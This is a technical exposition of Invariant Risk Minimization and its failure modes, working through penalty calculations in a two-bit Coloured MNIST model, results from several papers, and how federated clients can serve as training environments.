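Kamath and colleagues prove that scalar and linear classifiers accept the same predictors. These include every truly invariant predictor but can include others, so meeting this condition does not guarantee full invariance. For example, a rule that always predicts zero is accepted because any multiplier is optimal for it, even when the average label differs between environments. The ordinary loss usually rules it out.

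In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) explains why the classifier is linear. A zero derivative guarantees a minimum only if the loss is convex in the classifier, as it is for a linear classifier with squared error or cross-entropy. With a nonlinear classifier, the same penalty could be zero at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest. Arjovsky called designing a penalty for nonlinear classifiers a completely open problem.

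### The penalty in the two-bit model

The two-bit model is small enough to compute everything exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative for a predictor $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY]$.

The best predictor from the digit alone is $0.5X_1$. Its derivative is $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$ in both training environments, so it has no penalty. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data is $0.7X_2$. The average of $X_2 Y$ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so the derivatives are

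$$0.49 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.49 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = +0.07$$

In the pooled data the two derivatives cancel, because 0.7 minimises the pooled loss. Squaring each derivative before adding them prevents this and gives a sum of 0.0098. Computing the penalty therefore requires knowing which environment each example came from.

The total risk over the two environments is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for the digit. The digit predictor has the lower objective only if $0.0098\lambda$ exceeds 0.24, so $\lambda$ must be above about 24.5. The penalty is small because the best weight for colour differs only slightly between the two environments, whereas using colour greatly reduces the risk.

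A weight of 25 is still far too small, because the model can mix the two features. The ERM predictor is about $0.29X_1 + 0.60X_2$. The table shows predictors along a path from the ERM predictor to the digit predictor on which the two derivatives always cancel.

| Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Total risk | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.0036 |
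| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.0018 |
| 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.530 | 0.0004 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 |

The digit predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds about 87, but at $\lambda = 100$ the predictor in the third row has a lower objective than both. The pure digit predictor never minimises the objective at any finite $\lambda$. Near that predictor the penalty is almost flat, because it is the square of a gradient close to zero, while the ordinary loss still falls steadily as the weight on colour increases. For large $\lambda$ the remaining weight on colour is roughly $105/\lambda$, or about 0.01 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. This remaining weight affects the loss more than the accuracy. In the third row the digit already outweighs the colour, so the predicted label always follows the digit and test accuracy is 75%.

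The path exists only because the model can shift weight from colour to digit. If the model had only colour, with coefficient $b$, the penalty would be $b^2[(b - 0.8)^2 + (b - 0.6)^2]$. This is zero at $b = 0$, rises to a peak of 0.033 near $b = 0.36$, and has a second minimum near $b = 0.69$. A model that started at 0.7 and moved in small steps would stay between 0.685 and 0.7 however large $\lambda$ was, because it would have to cross the peak to remove colour altogether. A network that has learned colour but not yet digits may be in a similar position.

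Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this kind of behaviour with methods from the physics of phase transitions. They write a feature's coefficient as a product of two parameters, as in a two-layer linear network, and expand each method's penalty around the point where the coefficient is zero. If the leading term is of second order in the parameters, a finite penalty weight can remove a spurious feature completely. The leading term of the IRM penalty is of fourth order, so at any finite weight it shrinks the feature without removing it. Its higher-order terms have mixed signs, so they predict that reliance on the feature may rise and fall as $\lambda$ grows and may drop sharply at large values. IRM showed such uneven paths in their experiments with both the simple product model and small neural networks. Their data had clearly separated stable and spurious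 features, so the analysis may apply less well to large networks, where features are rarely so distinct.

### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, which give only a noisy estimate of the derivative. Squaring a noisy estimate gives an answer that is too high on average. If $\hat{g}$ is the estimate from one batch and $g$ is the true derivative,

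$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})$$

For the digit predictor in the two-bit model, the derivative for a single example is $-0.25$ when the digit matches the label and $+0.75$ when it does not. These average to zero, with a variance of 0.1875. In a batch of 32, the squared estimate therefore averages 0.0059 in each environment, although the true penalty is zero. That is more than the colour predictor's true penalty of 0.0049 per environment. The extra amount grows with the size of the predictions, so it also pushes the model towards weak predictions.

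Arjovsky and colleagues solve the problem with two independent batches from the same environment. They compute the derivative on each and multiply the two results. Because the errors are independent, the average of the product is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_1 \hat{g}_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}_2] = g^2$$

A single product can be negative, unlike a square, but the errors average out over many steps. The sample code shuffles the data from each environment, splits the losses into those at even and odd positions, and multiplies the average derivative of one half by that of the other. It also multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 100,000.

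*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) changes the penalty itself, squaring the derivative for each example and then taking the average. This version is linear in the data distribution, so one can combine the penalties of known environments to imitate unseen ones. But it includes the noise that the two-batch method removes. In the two-bit model, it gives the digit predictor a penalty of 0.1875 in each environment instead of zero. In the first environment, this is slightly more than the colour predictor's penalty of 0.1813.

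### The 2019 experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the three-variable regression, in which the causes and effects of $Y$ had ten dimensions each. They used eight set-ups, each with three training environments and 1,000 samples. The set-ups covered every combination of three choices: whether a hidden ten-dimensional variable influenced $Y$ and its causes and effects, whether a rotation mixed the inputs so that no single input was purely a cause or an effect, and whether the noise in $Y$ or the noise in its effects changed between environments. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by validation on one of the three environments.

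They compared the learned coefficients with the true ones. IRM had the most accurate coefficients in all eight set-ups, for both causes and effects, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) rejected most of the inputs, so it put little weight on the effects of $Y$ but made large errors on the causes. The rotated inputs are hard for ICP because it can only keep or drop whole variables, while IRM can learn a new combination of them. However, all the relations were linear, as the theory assumes.

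Coloured MNIST tested the method on a neural network. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

ERM relied mainly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours reversed. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the highest that colour and digit allow on new images from the same environments, so it must also have memorised some of its training images. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test.

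The greyscale model shows how accurate a network of this kind can be without colour information. IRM's test accuracy was within about six points of it. IRM's accuracy also fell by 3.9 points between training and test, against 0.5 for the greyscale model, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent. In the two-bit model, a small weight on colour never changes the predicted label, but it may do so when a real digit is ambiguous.

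Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the model's score. An invariant model's curves would coincide. The IRM curves were much closer together than the ERM curves but separated at extreme scores. The researchers suspected that the scarcity of examples there made the differences hard to estimate, and so hard to remove. Some of the curves also had shapes that no linear classifier could reproduce, so a penalty designed for nonlinear classifiers might have detected differences that IRMv1 missed.

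### The penalty as a total-variation term

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect the penalty to total variation, a tool from image processing. The total variation of a function, $\int |\nabla f|$, is the amount it changes over its domain. Denoising software can look for an image close to the original photograph with a low total variation, because noise adds many small changes in brightness. A related method uses the squared gradient, $\int |\nabla f|^2$.

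In their reading, the risk takes the place of the image and the classifier $w$ takes the place of the position in it. They treat the classifier as a function of the environment, so that a collection of environments becomes a collection of classifiers. The average penalty then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|^2\,\right]$$

which has the squared form of total variation. Minimising it favours a representation for which the risk changes little as the classifier moves from one environment's version to another's.

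This requires two strong conditions, that the representation is uncorrelated with the environment and that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. Lai and Wang consider this reasonable because the aim is to learn an invariant representation. But the representation is not invariant at the start of training, so the argument describes the penalty near a solution better than it explains how training reaches one. In IRMv1 itself, the multiplier is 1 in every environment, and the environments differ in their data.

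The main practical result is a new penalty, $(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_w R|])^2$, which averages the sizes of the gradients before squaring. If two environments have derivatives of $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, the original and new penalties both equal 0.0049. If the derivatives are 0 and 0.14, the original rises to 0.0098 and the new one stays at 0.0049. The new penalty therefore penalises one badly fitting environment less. In image processing, penalising unsquared gradient sizes is known to preserve sharp edges while smoothing the areas between them. Lai and Wang argue that it should similarly produce a risk that stays constant over ranges of environments.

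They also examine when a low value of the new objective guarantees a low worst-case risk. The penalty weight must be allowed to vary with the representation, because no fixed $\lambda$ makes the two agree in general. The training environments must also cover every environment the model will face, or be extended to do so, for example by taking linear combinations. This guarantee is much weaker than the original promise of working far outside the training range.

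The experimental gains over IRM were mostly small. In the hardest simulation, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.6%, with standard deviations of about three percentage points. In a test of recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading cue, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.5%. The largest gain was in predicting the prices of newer houses from those of older ones, where the mean squared error fell from 0.82 to 0.44. But ERM also scored 0.44 on that task, so the new penalty only closed the gap between IRM and ERM.

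In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) implement the variable penalty weight with a second neural network, which takes the parameters of the representation as input and returns $\lambda$. During training, this network maximises the weighted penalty while the main model minimises the whole objective. With the original squared penalty, learning $\lambda$ raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0% in the simulation and from 76.3% to 77.9% on the celebrity photographs. The error on house prices fell from 0.46 with ordinary IRM to 0.35. However, the earlier paper reported an error of 0.82 for ordinary IRM on the same dataset, with the same split by year of construction. The difference between the two baseline results is more than three times the gain from learning $\lambda$.

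## When the penalty is near zero but the predictor is not invariant

A low penalty in IRMv1 means only that rescaling the model's output would not help in any training environment. A model can meet this condition and still rely on spurious features, either because the rescaling test is too weak to detect them, because the training data cover too little of the input space, or because a large network makes the penalty vanish by memorising its examples. Noise in small samples can cause the opposite problem, where no useful predictor meets the condition exactly.

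### A spurious predictor that passes the scalar test

Kamath and colleagues found a failure in the two-bit model by making the digit more reliable, so that it disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. They compared ERM, IRM with an unrestricted classifier, and the scalar version of IRM, which requires the gradient-norm penalty to be exactly zero and is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

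| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training loss, 0.2 | Training loss, 0.25 | Test loss, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ERM weights give a test loss of 0.30, not the published 0.28, but the ranking is the same. The scalar version puts more weight on colour than ERM does, and its test loss is twice that of true IRM. Raising $\lambda$ makes the solution worse here because it moves it from the first row of the table towards the third.

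The algebra shows where the extra solution comes from. Write the predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of $X_1Y$ and $X_2Y$. Here $a$ is 0.8 everywhere, while $b$ is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The penalty is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab = w_1a + w_2b$$

in both environments. The reliability of colour, $b$, appears on both sides. If colour is more reliable, the prediction agrees better with the label, which raises the right-hand side. But colour then also agrees more often with the digit, so the predictions are larger on average, which raises the left-hand side. When $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, the two effects cancel and $b$ drops out, leaving

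$$w_2^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}$$

With $a = 0.8$ this gives $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = \pm 0.331$. Kamath and colleagues found these solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, then supplied the closed form. The solutions exist only if the digit's error rate is below 14.6% or above 85.4%. In the original Coloured MNIST the digit's error rate is 25%, so the two-bit version has no such solutions. Cross-entropy has the same problem when the digit's error rate is below 7.7%.

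Adding more environments of the same kind does not remove the extra solutions. The derivative inside the penalty is a straight-line function of the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. Further environments can only change which solution has the lowest ordinary loss. The scalar version selects the colour-reliant predictor when the average colour error across the training environments is below about 0.29, and the digit predictor when it is between 0.29 and 0.71.

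A more flexible classifier would detect the problem. When the digit is $+1$ and the colour is $-1$, the scalar version predicts 0.29. The expected label is then 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so the full invariance condition fails. At test time, when digit and colour agree, the model predicts 0.96 or $-0.96$, although both labels are equally likely.

This failure shows up in the test loss, and in a plot of the average label at each value of the model's score, with one curve per environment. It can't be seen in accuracy, because ERM, IRM and the scalar version all predict the label that matches the digit, and so are right 90% of the time in every environment.

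Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured images with the same error rates, using squared error and 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly, although the exact solutions imply that IRMv1 should do worse. For both methods, the network with the lowest training objective had about the same test loss as a rule that always predicts zero.

The networks differed from the theory in several ways. Their training used estimates from finite samples, and they might not have been able to classify the digits perfectly or have reached the best solution. Their input also mixed shape and colour in the same pixels. When Kamath and colleagues processed the greyscale image and the colour in separate branches, the disadvantage of IRMv1 became more visible, most clearly in a reversed task where colour was the invariant feature. The disadvantage was generally harder to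 see with cross-entropy.

### The reciprocal principle

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to how IRM makes environments agree. Let $o$ be the model's output. For squared error, the full IRM condition is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid o] = o$ in each environment, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid o]$ must be the same in all of them. The scalar version requires only $\mathbb{E}[oY] = \mathbb{E}[o^2]$ in each environment. Since $\mathbb{E}[o^2]$ can differ between environments, $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ can too, and the environments need not agree.

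Their alternative exchanges the roles of label and output. It requires the average output for each value of the label, $\mathbb{E}[o \mid Y]$, to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya call this principle MRI, for "Mirror Reflected IRM". The practical version, MRI-v1, compares one number per environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[oY] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[oY]$$

For the colour-reliant predictor in the two-bit model, this number is 0.70 in the first training environment and 0.67 in the second, so MRI-v1 rejects it. For any linear predictor in that model, the number differs between the environments by $w_2(b_1 - b_2)$, which is zero only if the weight on colour is zero.

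The constraint is linear in the weights, so a linear model with a convex loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are varied enough. Earlier proofs for IRMv1 needed binary labels and Gaussian noise.

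Huh and Baidya tested the method on four image tasks. Two used pictures of overlaid waves, where the direction of the coarse wave was the invariant feature and the direction of the fine wave was the spurious one. The others were the original Coloured MNIST and a version with less label noise. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 collapsed to outputs near zero in all four tasks. They therefore also used the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term that accumulates each constraint's violation during training, so it does not need an extreme penalty weight. The table gives the test losses with this method, alongside those of ERM and a reference model trained on data without the spurious correlation.

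| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, regression | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Waves, classification | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Coloured MNIST, less noise | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

In the last task, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had similar test accuracies (91% and 90%), but the loss of IRMv1 rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 at test, while that of MRI-v1 rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. This is the same pattern as in the two-bit model, where a predictor can use colour without changing its predicted labels. Tests for invariance should therefore compare losses as well as accuracies.

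MRI is stricter than IRM because it requires the label and the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment. Mount Sinai and the NIH would not meet this requirement because their pneumonia rates are very different. The proof also covers only linear models, and the single-number condition is necessary but not sufficient for full MRI invariance. Like IRM, MRI needs environments that overlap substantially. Neither method significantly outperformed ERM on two photograph collections whose environments differ in image style or background.

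### When several predictors are invariant

Even IRM with an unrestricted classifier can select a poor predictor if a problem has more than one invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features that each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given the first feature alone and $0.3X_2$ given the second alone, so each feature gives an invariant predictor. No invariant predictor uses both features, because their interaction changes between environments.

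The first feature takes its three values equally often everywhere. The second is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and ranges from $-1/6$ to $1/3$. A value of zero carries no information about the label. The losses of the two predictors are

$$R^e(0.3X_1) = 0.47 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R^e(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor. In an environment with $\theta$ close to $1/3$, the second feature is nearly always zero, and the loss rises to 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. In the hospital example, the second feature could be a sign that means the same thing everywhere but rarely appears in some hospitals' patients.

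One remedy would be to require the label and the features to have the same joint distribution in every environment, which would make IRM choose the first predictor. But no representation can satisfy this if the rate of disease differs between hospitals, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict. A practical warning sign is that the second predictor's loss varies between training environments with different values of $\theta$, while the first predictor's does not. This sign is not conclusive, because a good invariant predictor's loss also varies when some environments have noisier labels.

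### Invariance that ends where the training data end

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) traces the weakness to the flexibility of nonlinear representations. Such a representation can discard spurious features wherever there are training examples and keep them everywhere else. The resulting model looks almost perfectly invariant on the training environments.

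Their setting has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, a set of invariant features and $d_e$ spurious features. The spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each direction, centred at $\mu_e$ for one label and $-\mu_e$ for the other. The centre $\mu_e$ differs between environments. The model sees some transformation of all these features, from which it could in principle recover them, and it has unlimited training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct the misleading model as follows:

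1. Draw a ball around each training centre in the space of spurious features. In high dimensions nearly all examples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their centre, so a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ somewhat above 1, takes in almost everything.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation pass on only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, let it pass on all the features.
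4. Put the classifier that ERM would learn from all the features on top.

Inside the balls this model is identical to the best invariant predictor, and outside them it is identical to ERM. Theorem 6.1 states that the proportion of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon - 1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

and that the penalty is of order $p_\epsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that grows with $d_e$ and the size of the centres. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, $p_\epsilon$ is about 4 in a million and its square is about $10^{-11}$. The few examples outside the balls also have a lower ordinary loss than under true invariance. When $d_e$ is large enough, the IRMv1 objective will therefore often prefer the misleading model to the invariant one.

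If a new environment's centres lie far enough from all the training centres, almost none of its examples fall inside the balls, and the model makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious relation is also reversed strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 97.5% of the time, minus a small correction. Similar results hold for several other penalties based on invariance, so replacing the scalar test with one of them would not solve the problem.

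The theorem proves that a model with these properties exists, but not that training finds one. Rosenfeld and colleagues built theirs by hand, with a sharp boundary in a region that holds hardly any data. In the example with 100 spurious features, a training set of 50,000 images would on average contain fewer than one image outside the balls. Such a set gives almost no basis for choosing between the misleading model and the invariant one, so the outcome would depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

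Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in this setting IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM, because IRM is reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM should also work. Their conclusion depends on the new inputs lying outside the region of the training data. In Coloured MNIST the test images look just like the training images and only the link between colour and label changes, so the construction does not apply. For a group of hospitals, a new manufacturer's scanner could produce images outside the region the model was trained on, whereas a new policy on when to use the existing portable machines would not. Detecting the problem with the scanner requires labelled images from the new machine, because no measurement on the training environments can reveal it.

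### Sampling noise

All the results so far assume that we know the training distributions exactly. With finite data, the relation between an invariant feature and the label will differ slightly between environments by chance, so an exact invariance test rejects the feature.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated this with three two-bit environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 10%, 20% and 30%. With these exact rates, the scalar version finds the digit predictor. They then changed the digit's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the colour's to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. With 7,500 examples per environment, chance would produce a deviation of about half a percentage point in the digit's error rate. A deviation of that size left the scalar version with only the rule that always predicts zero.

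For a predictor that uses the digit alone, the best weight is now 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single non-zero weight is optimal in all of them. Adding colour gives the model a second weight, but the two weights must meet three conditions, one for each environment. Each further environment adds another condition, which makes an exact solution even less likely.

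IRMv1 is less brittle because it only penalises violations. The digit predictor $0.5X_1$ has a total penalty of 0.000051 in the changed environments and a total risk of 1.13. The zero predictor has no penalty and a total risk of 1.5, so it has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues calculated that small values of $\lambda$ gave similar predictors for the exact and the changed environments. Above a certain value, the predictor for the changed environments dropped abruptly to zero, but a larger sample makes a larger $\lambda$ safe.

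This failure is easy to recognise because the outputs shrink towards a constant and accuracy is poor in both training and testing. IRMv1's collapse in Huh and Baidya's experiments looked like this, although optimisation problems could also have caused it. Kamath and colleagues suggest a more tolerant constraint, which only requires the shared classifier's loss to be within a small margin of the best possible loss in each environment. They leave open how to implement this for an unrestricted classifier.

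Small samples can also produce a low penalty with a spurious predictor, and this case is harder to notice. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST with 25,000 images per environment, then with half and a quarter as many. The penalty came close to zero in every case, but test accuracy fell from 66.9% with the full data to 58.5% with half, and with a quarter the model resembled ERM even more.

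Their remedy, meta-IRM, drops the penalty. It takes a trial training step on one environment, measures the resulting loss on another, and adjusts the original parameters to reduce that loss. Adjustments that suit only the first environment tend to raise the loss in the second. The method also penalises differences between the losses measured after the trial steps.

Meta-IRM reached 70.4% with the full data and 68.3% with half. When Bae and colleagues used the same environment for both steps, accuracy fell to 13.6%, so the gain depends on testing each step in a different environment. The method requires second derivatives, and an approximation that omits them to reduce computation reached only 59.1%. In a harder task, the images also had a small patch in one corner, whose position was a second spurious feature. Meta-IRM reached 54.5% on this task, far above IRMv1's 13.4% but barely better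 than guessing.

### Networks that fit every training example

Modern networks often have enough parameters to fit all their training data, and a perfect fit makes the penalty useless. With cross-entropy, the derivative inside the penalty is almost zero once every predicted probability nearly equals its label, whichever features the network used.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* bounds this effect. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the derivative can change with the multiplier. If the derivative were larger, a single gradient step on the multiplier would bring the loss below zero, which is impossible for a nonnegative loss. The bound is most worrying when the training environments are alike and a spurious feature predicts the label well in all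 of them, because the loss and the penalty are then both low without either being evidence of invariance.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are simple problems where no training method can produce a linear classifier that both fits all the training data and is invariant. The title refers to benign overfitting, the observation that large models often work well on new data from the same distribution despite fitting their training data perfectly.

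In their model each input has more dimensions than there are training examples, and consists of

$$y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\mu_c$ is the direction of the invariant signal, and $\mu_s$ is the perpendicular direction of the spurious one. The number $\theta$, between $-1$ and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious relation in an environment. One of the two training environments has $\theta = 1$. The researchers judge a classifier by its robust error, which is its highest error rate across all values of $\theta$.

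Their Theorem 1 states that, for suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, the following hold with a probability of at least 99% each:

- A two-stage algorithm that does not insist on fitting every example achieves a robust error below any chosen target.
- A plain average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, fits every training example.
- Any classifier learned from the data that fits every example with a certain minimum margin has a robust error of at least 50%. The margin can be as small as one likes, as long as it is fixed in advance.

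The proof first shows that the learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, because the data contain almost no information about directions outside their span. In so many dimensions, the noise in different examples is also nearly at right angles. Whether the classifier gets an example right therefore depends largely on that example's weight, and fitting them all requires giving each one a large enough positive weight.

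Suppose that $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. After multiplication by the labels, the average input is $\mu_c + \mu_s$ in the first and $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$ in the second. Twice the second average minus the first is $\mu_c$, the invariant classifier. But this combination puts negative weight on the examples from the first environment, so it tends to misclassify them. With only positive weights, the spurious parts cannot cancel. They could cancel if the relation were reversed in the second environment, so for two environments of equal size, the theorem requires $\theta$ in the second to be no lower than about $-0.01$.

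The invariant classifier $\mu_c$ can fit all the training data, but so can many other classifiers, and no algorithm can reliably tell which one is invariant. Wald and colleagues also found in simulations that several popular methods for removing spurious features fit their training data perfectly when there are many more dimensions than examples.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee for methods that fit all the training data, but it does not show that every large network will fail. It applies to linear classifiers and Gaussian data, with signal strengths chosen to make the problem hard. For instance, when the environments are of equal size and the margin is small, the theorem requires the spurious signal to be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one.

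The warning sign is a training accuracy higher than the invariant features alone could support. In Coloured MNIST this means anything clearly above 75%. In medical data it could mean a perfect fit to labels that doctors are known to sometimes get wrong. The natural response is to limit how closely the network can fit. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2022 by pruning, or removing some of the network's connections, which allowed IRMv1 to work in larger models.

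### Adding an information bottleneck

A related problem arises even with unlimited data if the invariant features completely determine the label. Suppose an animal's shape always shows whether it is a cow. A representation that encodes both shape and background satisfies the IRM constraint, because once the shape is known, the background makes no difference to the expected label. But a classifier trained on that representation may put weight on the background and fail when the background changes.

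In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove that invariance alone is insufficient in such cases. They add an information bottleneck, a constraint that limits how much information the representation carries. The bottleneck favours a representation with shape alone over one with shape and background, since the background is not needed to predict the label. They prove that combining invariance with the bottleneck addresses key failures of this kind, and that it keeps the advantages of IRM when the invariant features do not determine the label.

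These guarantees hold only under certain conditions. Linear classification requires much stronger restrictions on how the environments may differ than linear regression does, and Ahuja and colleagues show that out-of-distribution generalisation is impossible without those restrictions. In Huh and Baidya's wave classification task, the bottleneck method did significantly worse than MRI-v1, but the task had noisy labels, so it did not test the case for which the bottleneck was designed.

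### Extrapolating the penalty

When training environments are too alike, distribution extrapolation combines their per-example penalties to imitate unseen environments. One version, the max-min mm-IRMv1, gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and allows negative weights on the others. For example, with two environments and a minimum weight of $-1$, it uses twice the larger penalty minus the smaller. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties to their sum.

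The researchers first tested both on a regression with five causes and five effects of the label. The two training environments differed only in their noise levels, which the researchers brought closer together in steps. The table shows the mean squared error in the coefficients of the causes, whose true values are all 1.

| Noise levels | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 ± 0.84 | 0.41 ± 0.65 | 0.22 ± 0.37 |
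| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.31 |

The gain is small in the first row compared with the variation between runs, but clear in the second. In the third, mm-IRMv1 did better than IRMv1, but a model that gave every cause a coefficient of zero would have had an error of exactly 1. Extrapolation therefore helps when the environments differ moderately, but it cannot make up for a near absence of differences in the data.

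On Coloured MNIST, a network of 11.7 million parameters reached a test accuracy of 64.7% with IRMv1, 68.1% with v-IRMv1 and 66.8% with mm-IRMv1. Over the last 50 passes through the data, the ordinary IRMv1 penalty was close to zero for the model trained on it but stayed higher for the two new versions. Since the new versions were more accurate at test, the size of the penalty was a poor guide to which model was more invariant.

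Across four image datasets, v-IRMv1 was on average only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than IRMv1, and mm-IRMv1 was slightly less accurate. mm-IRMv1, the max-min version, is unstable in large networks because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly during training. Each result is an average of only three runs. For Coloured MNIST, the researchers also chose between models using validation data from the test environment, which would not be available for a hospital that had not yet joined the federation.

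## Treating clients as environments, and how many are needed

The simplest way to use IRM in federated learning is to treat each client as one environment. $R^e$ is then the risk on client $e$'s data, and the sum over environments becomes a sum over clients. Whether this works depends on how the clients differ and how many there are.

### What makes a client a usable environment

Like any IRM environments, clients must differ in their spurious relations but share the same relation of interest. Each client also needs enough data to estimate the gradient inside the penalty.

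The two-bit model shows roughly how much data that is. The colour-only predictor $0.7X_2$ has a derivative of $-0.07$ in one training environment and $+0.07$ in the other. With $n$ examples, the standard errors of the two estimates are $0.42/\sqrt{n}$ and $0.56/\sqrt{n}$. Each derivative is two standard errors from zero when the first client has 144 examples and the second has 256. Most hospitals have far more X-rays than that. With 20 labelled photographs on a phone, the standard error is about 0.09 or 0.13, depending on the environment, which is larger than the derivative.

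Averaging over many phones can make up for this. If each phone estimates the squared derivative by the two-batch method, with 10 examples per batch, the average over about 150 phones is two standard errors from zero.

A federation of hospitals tends to have plenty of data in each environment but may have too few environments, while a federation of phones can have millions of environments with very little data in each. Merging phones into groups, for example by country, gives each environment more data but averages away the differences within a group.

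### Clients that do not meet the conditions

Clients with identical distributions count as one environment, however many there are. Ten hospitals that use their portable machines in exactly the same way are no more informative about spurious features than one large hospital. Near-identical clients are little better, since *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports that the penalties of many IRM variants are highly sensitive to a lack of diversity.

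Mixing several sources in one client can hide useful differences between them. Suppose colour is wrong for 10% of images from a hospital's wards and 20% of images from its emergency department, and each supplies half of the images. Colour's error rate across the whole hospital is then 15%. A second hospital with the same mix would look identical, although either hospital could have supplied two good environments by treating its departments separately.

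Sometimes a client has no record of the sources its data came from. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) infer environments from patterns in the representation of a model trained with ERM, and report preliminary success on Coloured MNIST in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*.

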